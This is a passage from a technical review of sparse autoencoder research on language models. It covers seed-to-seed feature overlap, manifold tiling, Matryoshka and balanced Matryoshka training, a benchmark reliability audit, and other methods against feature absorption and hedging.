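Matching across widths is hard to interpret if two dictionaries of the same width already disagree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30%.

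With nine seeds, about 35% of each dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight, so the nine dictionaries contain about 103,000 unmatched latents, more than three times the width of a single dictionary. If every unmatched latent counted as a separate feature, training more dictionaries would keep adding to the total. Many of these latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another dictionary has almost nothing in common with it.

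In the Pythia experiments, overlap fell as the dictionaries became wider. Hedging is an unlikely cause, because measured hedging declines with width, which should make directions more consistent. Absorption increases with width, but Paulo and Belrose argue that it isn't the main cause, because overlap was higher at a lower L0 and after longer training, and they expect absorption to be worse in both cases. They also found no absorption in these dictionaries, though they note that the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream and may not work on the layers they used.

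Paulo and Belrose's matching rule gives another way to check whether absorption explains the unmatched latents. Suppose two dictionaries have the same parent latent, but a different set of three children absorbs it in each. With the proof's dictionary, the parent's decoder directions would be identical, while its encoder directions would have a cosine of only 0.25. Absorption by different children should therefore produce many pairs with similar decoders and dissimilar encoders. But they found that encoder and decoder similarity were strongly correlated, so such absorption can't account for most of the unmatched latents.

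A shortage of latents for rare features is a better explanation. The latents that matched across all nine seeds tended to be those that fire most often, and the rarest tended to have no match. If there are far more rare features than latents available for them, each run will learn a different selection. Wider dictionaries have more rare latents, so a smaller share of their latents would match. This explanation also fits the coverage results for Claude 3 Sonnet, where a concept near the frequency threshold had only an even chance of having a latent. Another run might well have latents for a similar percentage of boroughs, but for a different set of them.

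Suvorikova and colleagues also found that weakly active latents contribute heavily to the mismatch between seeds. They ranked latents by average squared activation in dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents on three small models. The lowest-ranked latents, which together held 10% of the total squared activation, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch. The highest-ranked latents, which held half of the total, accounted for 16% to 29%.

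Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds with the standard sparsity penalty than with TopK. This may help explain why 94% of latents matched in the comparison by Leask and colleagues, who used a sparsity penalty and compared only decoder directions. For TopK dictionaries, much of any difference between two widths could be due to the random seed. Training several seeds at each width would show how much.

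### Latents that tile a curved feature

A dictionary can also gain latents without gaining features. Some features may be curves or surfaces in activation space instead of single directions, like the ring of months described earlier. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, call such features manifolds. They trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, with each latent covering a shorter arc. This improvement could continue for dozens of latents before levelling off.

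They treat training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N ,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature and $N$ is the width. If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each. The best dictionary then covers the $N$ most common features, and the number of latents is also the number of features found.

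With manifolds, another latent for a common feature can be worth more than the first latent for a rare one. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to width. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

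With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, ten times as many latents would find about 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all others were single directions, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, and almost all the other latents went to that manifold.

Tiling would make coverage rise more slowly than the number of latents, as absorption can. It would also make latents from different widths or seeds hard to match, because two dictionaries can divide the same circle at different points. This mismatch could look like hedging, as in the example of the months.

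Nobody knows whether real dictionaries behave this way. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because it depends on the frequencies of a model's true features and the shapes of its manifolds, and they could measure neither. When they used toy manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not tile them, and the loss levelled off early. If features in language models vary in strength in this way, tiling may not be a serious problem.

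Their model also assumes that each latent belongs to a single feature and that features are at right angles to each other, and they acknowledge that absorption violates these assumptions. The angles between neighbouring latents in a trained dictionary could help to distinguish absorption from tiling. Latents that tile a low-dimensional manifold should have cosine similarities close to 1 with their neighbours. Child latents that absorb the same parent would be further apart, with a cosine of 0.5 in the earlier example and less if the parent is weaker than its children. Michaud and colleagues measured these similarities in dictionaries for language and vision models and found some differences between them, but could not settle whether tiling occurs.

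## Training changes that trade absorption against hedging

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the training loss to preserve general latents in a wide dictionary. The method greatly reduces measured absorption in Gemma-2-2B by making the general latents work as a narrow dictionary, but narrow dictionaries cause feature hedging.

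### The nested loss

A Matryoshka autoencoder puts its latents in a fixed order and defines nested groups of them, with sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. Each group must reconstruct the input without help from later latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A version with a sparsity penalty adds the penalty for each group as well.

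The toy hierarchy from earlier, in which the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose that the inner group contains only the parent latent. Its average squared error depends on what the latent does:

| Parent latent | Error of the inner group |
|---|---|
| Absorbed (silent when the child is present) | 0.100 |
| Correct | 0.050 |
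| Hedged (the best blend of parent and child) | 0.038 |

If the parent latent is absorbed, the inner group has no active latent when the child is present, because the child's latent belongs to a later group. Complete absorption therefore adds 0.050 to the reconstruction loss and reduces the sparsity penalties by at most $0.1\lambda$. It lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5, whereas the toy experiments on absorption used $\lambda = 0.00003$.

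But the correct latent isn't the best one for the inner group either, because the group hedges like any one-latent dictionary. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on 20 artificial features arranged in a tree. In a standard autoencoder with 20 latents, parent latents stopped firing when their children were present. In a Matryoshka autoencoder of the same size, they kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true features except for small overlaps. Slight hedging would produce such overlaps, but the paper doesn't examine their cause.

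### Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B

For the main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with nested groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They used BatchTopK and 500 million tokens, and compared the results with SAEBench dictionaries trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the two types scored as follows:

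| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The five nested reconstructions made training about 50% slower. The reconstructions were slightly worse, but at higher L0 they preserved the language model's predictions about as well as those of other autoencoders. Matryoshka dictionaries did better than BatchTopK at every L0 in probing tests that predict a label from a single latent.

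As width increased from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka dictionaries improved or stayed level on almost all measures, while other types often got worse. This advantage may depend on the language model, since on GPT-2 small, Matryoshka dictionaries often had the highest mean first-letter absorption of the standard types.

The number of latents does come closer to the number of features for the first letters in Gemma-2-2B. One latent per letter gives 26 latents, whereas three per letter gives 78. The evidence for the rest of the dictionary is weaker. Bussmann and colleagues repeated the test in which a second, smaller autoencoder breaks decoder directions into shared components. At their largest width, the components explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK directions and 42% in Matryoshka directions, so Matryoshka latents still share a good deal with one another, though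 less than BatchTopK latents do.

Bussmann and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a chess-playing model, where they could test coverage directly against known properties of the board. Matryoshka dictionaries matched other types at low L0 and did slightly worse at high L0. The chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 uses up much of the space, and the researchers give this result less weight than those from Gemma-2-2B. Still, a large fall in absorption on letters doesn't guarantee that a dictionary covers more features.

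### Balancing the two errors

Chanin and colleagues tried to make absorption and hedging cancel, because absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent latent's encoder and hedging adds it. Their balanced Matryoshka autoencoder multiplies the loss of each nested group by a weight $\beta_m$. It is an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder when every weight is 1, and a standard autoencoder when every weight except the full dictionary's is zero.

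They demonstrated this with a parent feature that occurs on 25% of inputs and three children, each present on 15% of the parent's occurrences. The inner group held one latent, and training started from the correct dictionary to show how the loss would change it. The parent latent's encoder gained positive amounts of all three children when only the inner loss trained it, and negative amounts when the inner loss had zero weight. At $\beta = 0.25$ the two effects nearly cancelled, and the dictionary was almost correct.

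A rough calculation shows what the weight does. Consider one child, present on a share $q$ of the parent's occurrences. If the parent latent writes an amount $b$ of the child's direction whenever it fires, the inner group makes a smaller error when the child is present and a larger one when it is absent. The full dictionary can correct the first case by firing the child's latent less strongly, but it can't correct the second. The total squared error is lowest at

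$$b = \frac{\beta q}{\beta + 1 - q} .$$

With $q = 0.15$, this gives 0.15 when only the inner loss counts, 0.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.03 at $\beta = 0.25$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore reduces hedging in the decoder. Absorption cancels hedging only in the encoder, because it leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged. As a result, a balanced latent can fire correctly while its decoder direction still contains a little of its children's directions.

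The pull towards absorption follows a different rule, which does not depend on how often the child feature occurs. If the parent latent's activation drops by $\delta$ when the child is present, the sparsity penalties fall by about $\lambda(1+\beta)\delta$ and the inner group's squared error rises by $\beta\delta^2$. Both changes occur only when the child is present, so its frequency scales them equally, and the best value of $\delta$ is $\lambda(1+\beta)/(2\beta)$ for every child.

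One weight therefore can't suit every family of features. Hedging is stronger for more common children, while the pull towards absorption is about the same for all. Chanin and colleagues tested children present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences and found that $\beta = 0.17$ gave roughly the best balance. At that weight, the formula gives hedging of 0.003, 0.035 and 0.127 respectively. A pull towards absorption strong enough to cancel the middle value is too strong for the rarest child and too weak for the most common. The trained autoencoder showed this pattern, with slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common.

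As a next step, Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent. A weight for each inner latent would not have helped in this toy model, which has only one inner latent. Balancing all three children would require a separate weight for each pair of parent and child, and in a language model those pairs are unknown.

### Balanced dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B

In the language-model experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 40 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. The nested groups had 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller group's weight was the next larger group's weight times a fixed multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.75, for example, the group of 128 had a weight of $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$. They trained ten dictionaries from different random seeds for each multiplier.

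A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than either 0 (a standard autoencoder) or 1 (an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder) on three measures:

- feature splitting in the first-letter task
- probing with a small number of latents
- targeted probe perturbation, which removes the latents most relevant to one class and checks that only the recognition of that class suffers.

Absorption was still low at a multiplier of 0.75. Scores on a fourth measure, spurious correlation removal, were better at higher multipliers. This measure uses a classifier trained on data in which two properties always coincide, such as profession and gender, and tests whether removing a few latents stops the classifier from relying on the unwanted property. Chanin and colleagues expected the results to match those for targeted probe perturbation and could not explain why they didn't.

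Bussmann and colleagues had already seen part of the trade-off. When they gave smaller groups less weight, reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better, but absorption increased. Using ten nested groups instead of five reduced absorption slightly, but reconstructions preserved predictions less well and interpretability scores fell.

None of these experiments measured hedging in the Gemma dictionaries. The evidence that a lower multiplier reduces hedging comes from the toy models and from benchmark scores that hedging is expected to lower.

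### The SAEBench audit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin later tested whether six of the benchmark's measures give scores that are stable, improve as a dictionary trains, and agree with the ground truth on synthetic data. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal failed several of these tests.

Chanin recommends against using either targeted probe perturbation or spurious correlation removal to score dictionaries. When Chanin scored one Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds, targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents removed had a standard deviation equal to 23% of its mean. With 500 latents removed, both measures declined during training, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. On synthetic data, targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting of ten latents barely correlated with how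 well a dictionary's directions matched the true features. At the same setting, spurious correlation removal ranked a dictionary built from the true features below 11 of 35 trained ones.

Averaging over ten seeds per multiplier in the balancing experiment reduces random noise but can't correct a measure that tracks the wrong thing. The result for targeted probe perturbation therefore doesn't support a multiplier of 0.75, and the contrary result for spurious correlation removal doesn't count against it. The disagreement between the two results needs no special explanation. Because both measures are flawed in this way, the large gains on them that Bussmann and colleagues had cited are not evidence that Matryoshka latents separate concepts better.

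Probing did better in the audit. On synthetic data, accuracy with a single latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the match between learned and true directions. But the benchmark's standard version uses only a few datasets and has trouble distinguishing similar dictionaries. When Chanin compared four Matryoshka variants with different numbers of nested levels, using three training seeds for each, a different variant scored best on single-latent probing with each seed. A newer version with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit. Ten seeds can detect smaller differences than three, so the probing advantage at 0.75 may be real, but the experiment should be repeated with the newer version.

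The audit left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than overall quality. It also left out feature splitting, which comes from the same first-letter test. Still, the drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is hard to attribute to noise, and it agrees with the toy models and the loss calculation. Matryoshka autoencoders also had the highest firing accuracy in *SynthSAEBench*, which doesn't depend on any of the audited measures. The evidence therefore still supports Matryoshka training as a remedy for first-letter absorption in Gemma-2-2B, but the case for 0.75 as the best balance is much weaker because it now rests on feature splitting and a noisy probing test.

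### Tied weights

A simpler remedy is to tie the encoder and decoder weights, which prevents the mismatch between them that absorption requires. Suppose a tied dictionary has a parent latent along $f_1$ and an absorbing child latent along $f_1 + f_2$. When both features are present, the parent latent also fires at full strength, so the reconstruction includes $f_1$ twice.

Tied weights removed absorption completely in toy models, the only setting in which this has been shown. They worked even with ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was then no longer exact. Unlike an untied encoder, a tied one can't subtract the interference between overlapping features, so reconstruction could be worse in a language model, where overlap is widespread.

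Tied weights do not reduce hedging, and the earlier loss calculation for a hedged latent assumed them. When the dictionary has a latent for every feature, tying could make the number of latents match the number of features, as it did in the toy models. But if the dictionary is too narrow, each latent would still contain some of the missing features.

### Orthogonality penalties

Other methods penalise latents for having similar decoder directions, since an absorbing child latent points partly along its parent's direction. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a term of this kind to a TopK autoencoder. In effect, it is

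$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 ,$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are decoder directions. An absorbing pair in the toy hierarchy has a cosine similarity of 0.71 and adds $0.5\lambda$ to the loss, while a correct pair adds nothing.

In a language model, the penalty on an absorbing pair may be small. If the latent for "short" in Gemma-2-2B is about as similar to the "starts with S" latent as it is to the first-letter probe (0.12), the pair adds $0.014\lambda$. Two correct latents whose features have a cosine similarity of 0.15, the average between closest neighbours in *SynthSAEBench*, would add $0.023\lambda$, so the penalty would push the correct pair apart harder than the absorbing one.

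The penalty also can't prevent hedging in the basic case, because the missing feature has no decoder direction of its own for it to compare. It could have only a weak effect, and only when several latents mix in the same missing feature.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead adds a penalty to the top level of a two-level dictionary that pushes each latent's encoder direction to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of other latents. The penalty aims to prevent duplicates, such as several latents for "dog". It would not penalize absorption in the simplest case, the proof's dictionary. There, the dot product of the parent's encoder direction and the child's decoder direction is $(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_2 + \delta f_1) = 0$, whatever the degree of absorption. The child's encoder direction is also orthogonal to the parent's decoder direction.

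A newer method, *C²R* (2026), acts on latents' activations across many inputs, whereas the earlier OrtSAE applies a uniform penalty to decoder directions. *C²R* claims to protect latents for rare features better than OrtSAE does, and reports further improvement when the two are combined. Its theory depends on a condition about how two latents in an absorbing pair divide their activation. Of the pairs tested, 88.1% met the condition, and the exceptions had little absorption. The paper's comparisons score absorption, splitting, the merging of separate concepts, reconstruction and interpretability, but do not directly measure hedging or coverage.

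A lower absorption score does not necessarily make the feature count more accurate. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows this with dictionaries in which each latent can fire only when two simpler units are both active. On Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values from 8 to 64, these dictionaries tended to have less absorption than TopK dictionaries. But they split first-letter features at a similar rate, so the number of latents counted for each letter would be about the same.

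### Subspace latents

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware autoencoder uses groups of decoder directions as its units instead of single directions. The directions in a group switch on and off together. One group can represent the whole ring of months, and its internal coordinates show which month is present. The autoencoder keeps the groups that respond most strongly to each input, and a further penalty encourages each group to use no more dimensions than it needs.

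Their version for GPT-2 small has 4,096 groups of six directions, or 24,576 directions in total, and 20 groups are active on each token. They compared it with standard dictionaries of the same total size, trained on the same 300 million tokens with a target L0 of 120. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK and the subspace version:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Subspace groups |
|---|---|---|
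| First-letter absorption, mean | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| First-letter absorption, full | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Concept-family absorption, mean | 55.2% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Preservation of the model's predictions | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Automated interpretability | 87.7% | 83.2% |

The accuracy test uses either one group or up to six ordinary latents to identify, for example, which weekday a text mentions, so both types had at most six directions. On Mistral-7B, mean first-letter absorption was 25.9%, compared with 66.1% for the published standard dictionary.

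Part of the gain on concept families comes from scoring each group as a whole, which gives one unit six directions to cover a family. With groups of two directions instead of six, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the 46.4% of an ordinary Matryoshka dictionary. First-letter absorption, scored on individual coordinates, rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, so the improvement on letters doesn't depend much on group size.

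Groups help with counting curved features but leave the count uncertain. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents in the standard dictionary for their response to month names, compared with 8 groups in the subspace version. Eight is still too many if the months form a single feature. In GPT-2 small, one group responds to days, months, years and seasons. It may represent a general feature for time, or it may combine several features that occur in similar contexts. A group has more capacity than a single latent to mix in correlated features, and the experiments don't measure hedging.

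Counting dimensions inside the groups doesn't give a reliable feature count either. On synthetic data with known subspaces, the penalty reduced the effective number of dimensions from 7.1 to 4.2 in groups matched to one-dimensional features, where the correct number was 1.

### A distilled core

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a small set of latents that stay useful when training starts again. They began with a SAEBench Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and repeated these steps seven times:

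1. Score each latent in the innermost group by its estimated effect on the language model's next-token loss. The estimate multiplies the latent's activation by the loss gradient along its decoder direction.
2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Train a new dictionary on 500 million tokens, with the core's encoder directions copied and frozen and everything else starting afresh.

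After the seventh round of training and a final selection, 197 latents belonged to both of the last two cores. The researchers then trained new dictionaries around these 197 encoder directions. As a control, they froze the same number of random directions, whose activity fell towards zero during training. The distilled directions stayed in use, so the selection had found directions that help reconstruction.

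The new dictionaries had lower absorption than ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries, but automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. In the main comparison, the core latents didn't count towards the limit on active latents, which gave these dictionaries an advantage. A second version without that exemption showed similar trends.

Freezing the encoder may itself explain part of the lower absorption, because training can no longer subtract a new child feature's direction from a core latent. Freezing could also preserve hedging. The core comes from the innermost group, where hedging should be strongest, and any part of a child's direction already in a frozen encoder stays there even if the child later gets its own latent. Martin-Linares and Ling did not test for this.

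The figure of 197 depends on the 90% threshold, the rule of intersecting the last two cores, and L0, so it is also not an estimate of how many general features the model has. In trials with other settings, many core latents carried over between rounds only when the L0 target was 160 or 320. The other 65,000 or so latents in each new dictionary train in the usual way, so their number still depends on the width the researchers chose.
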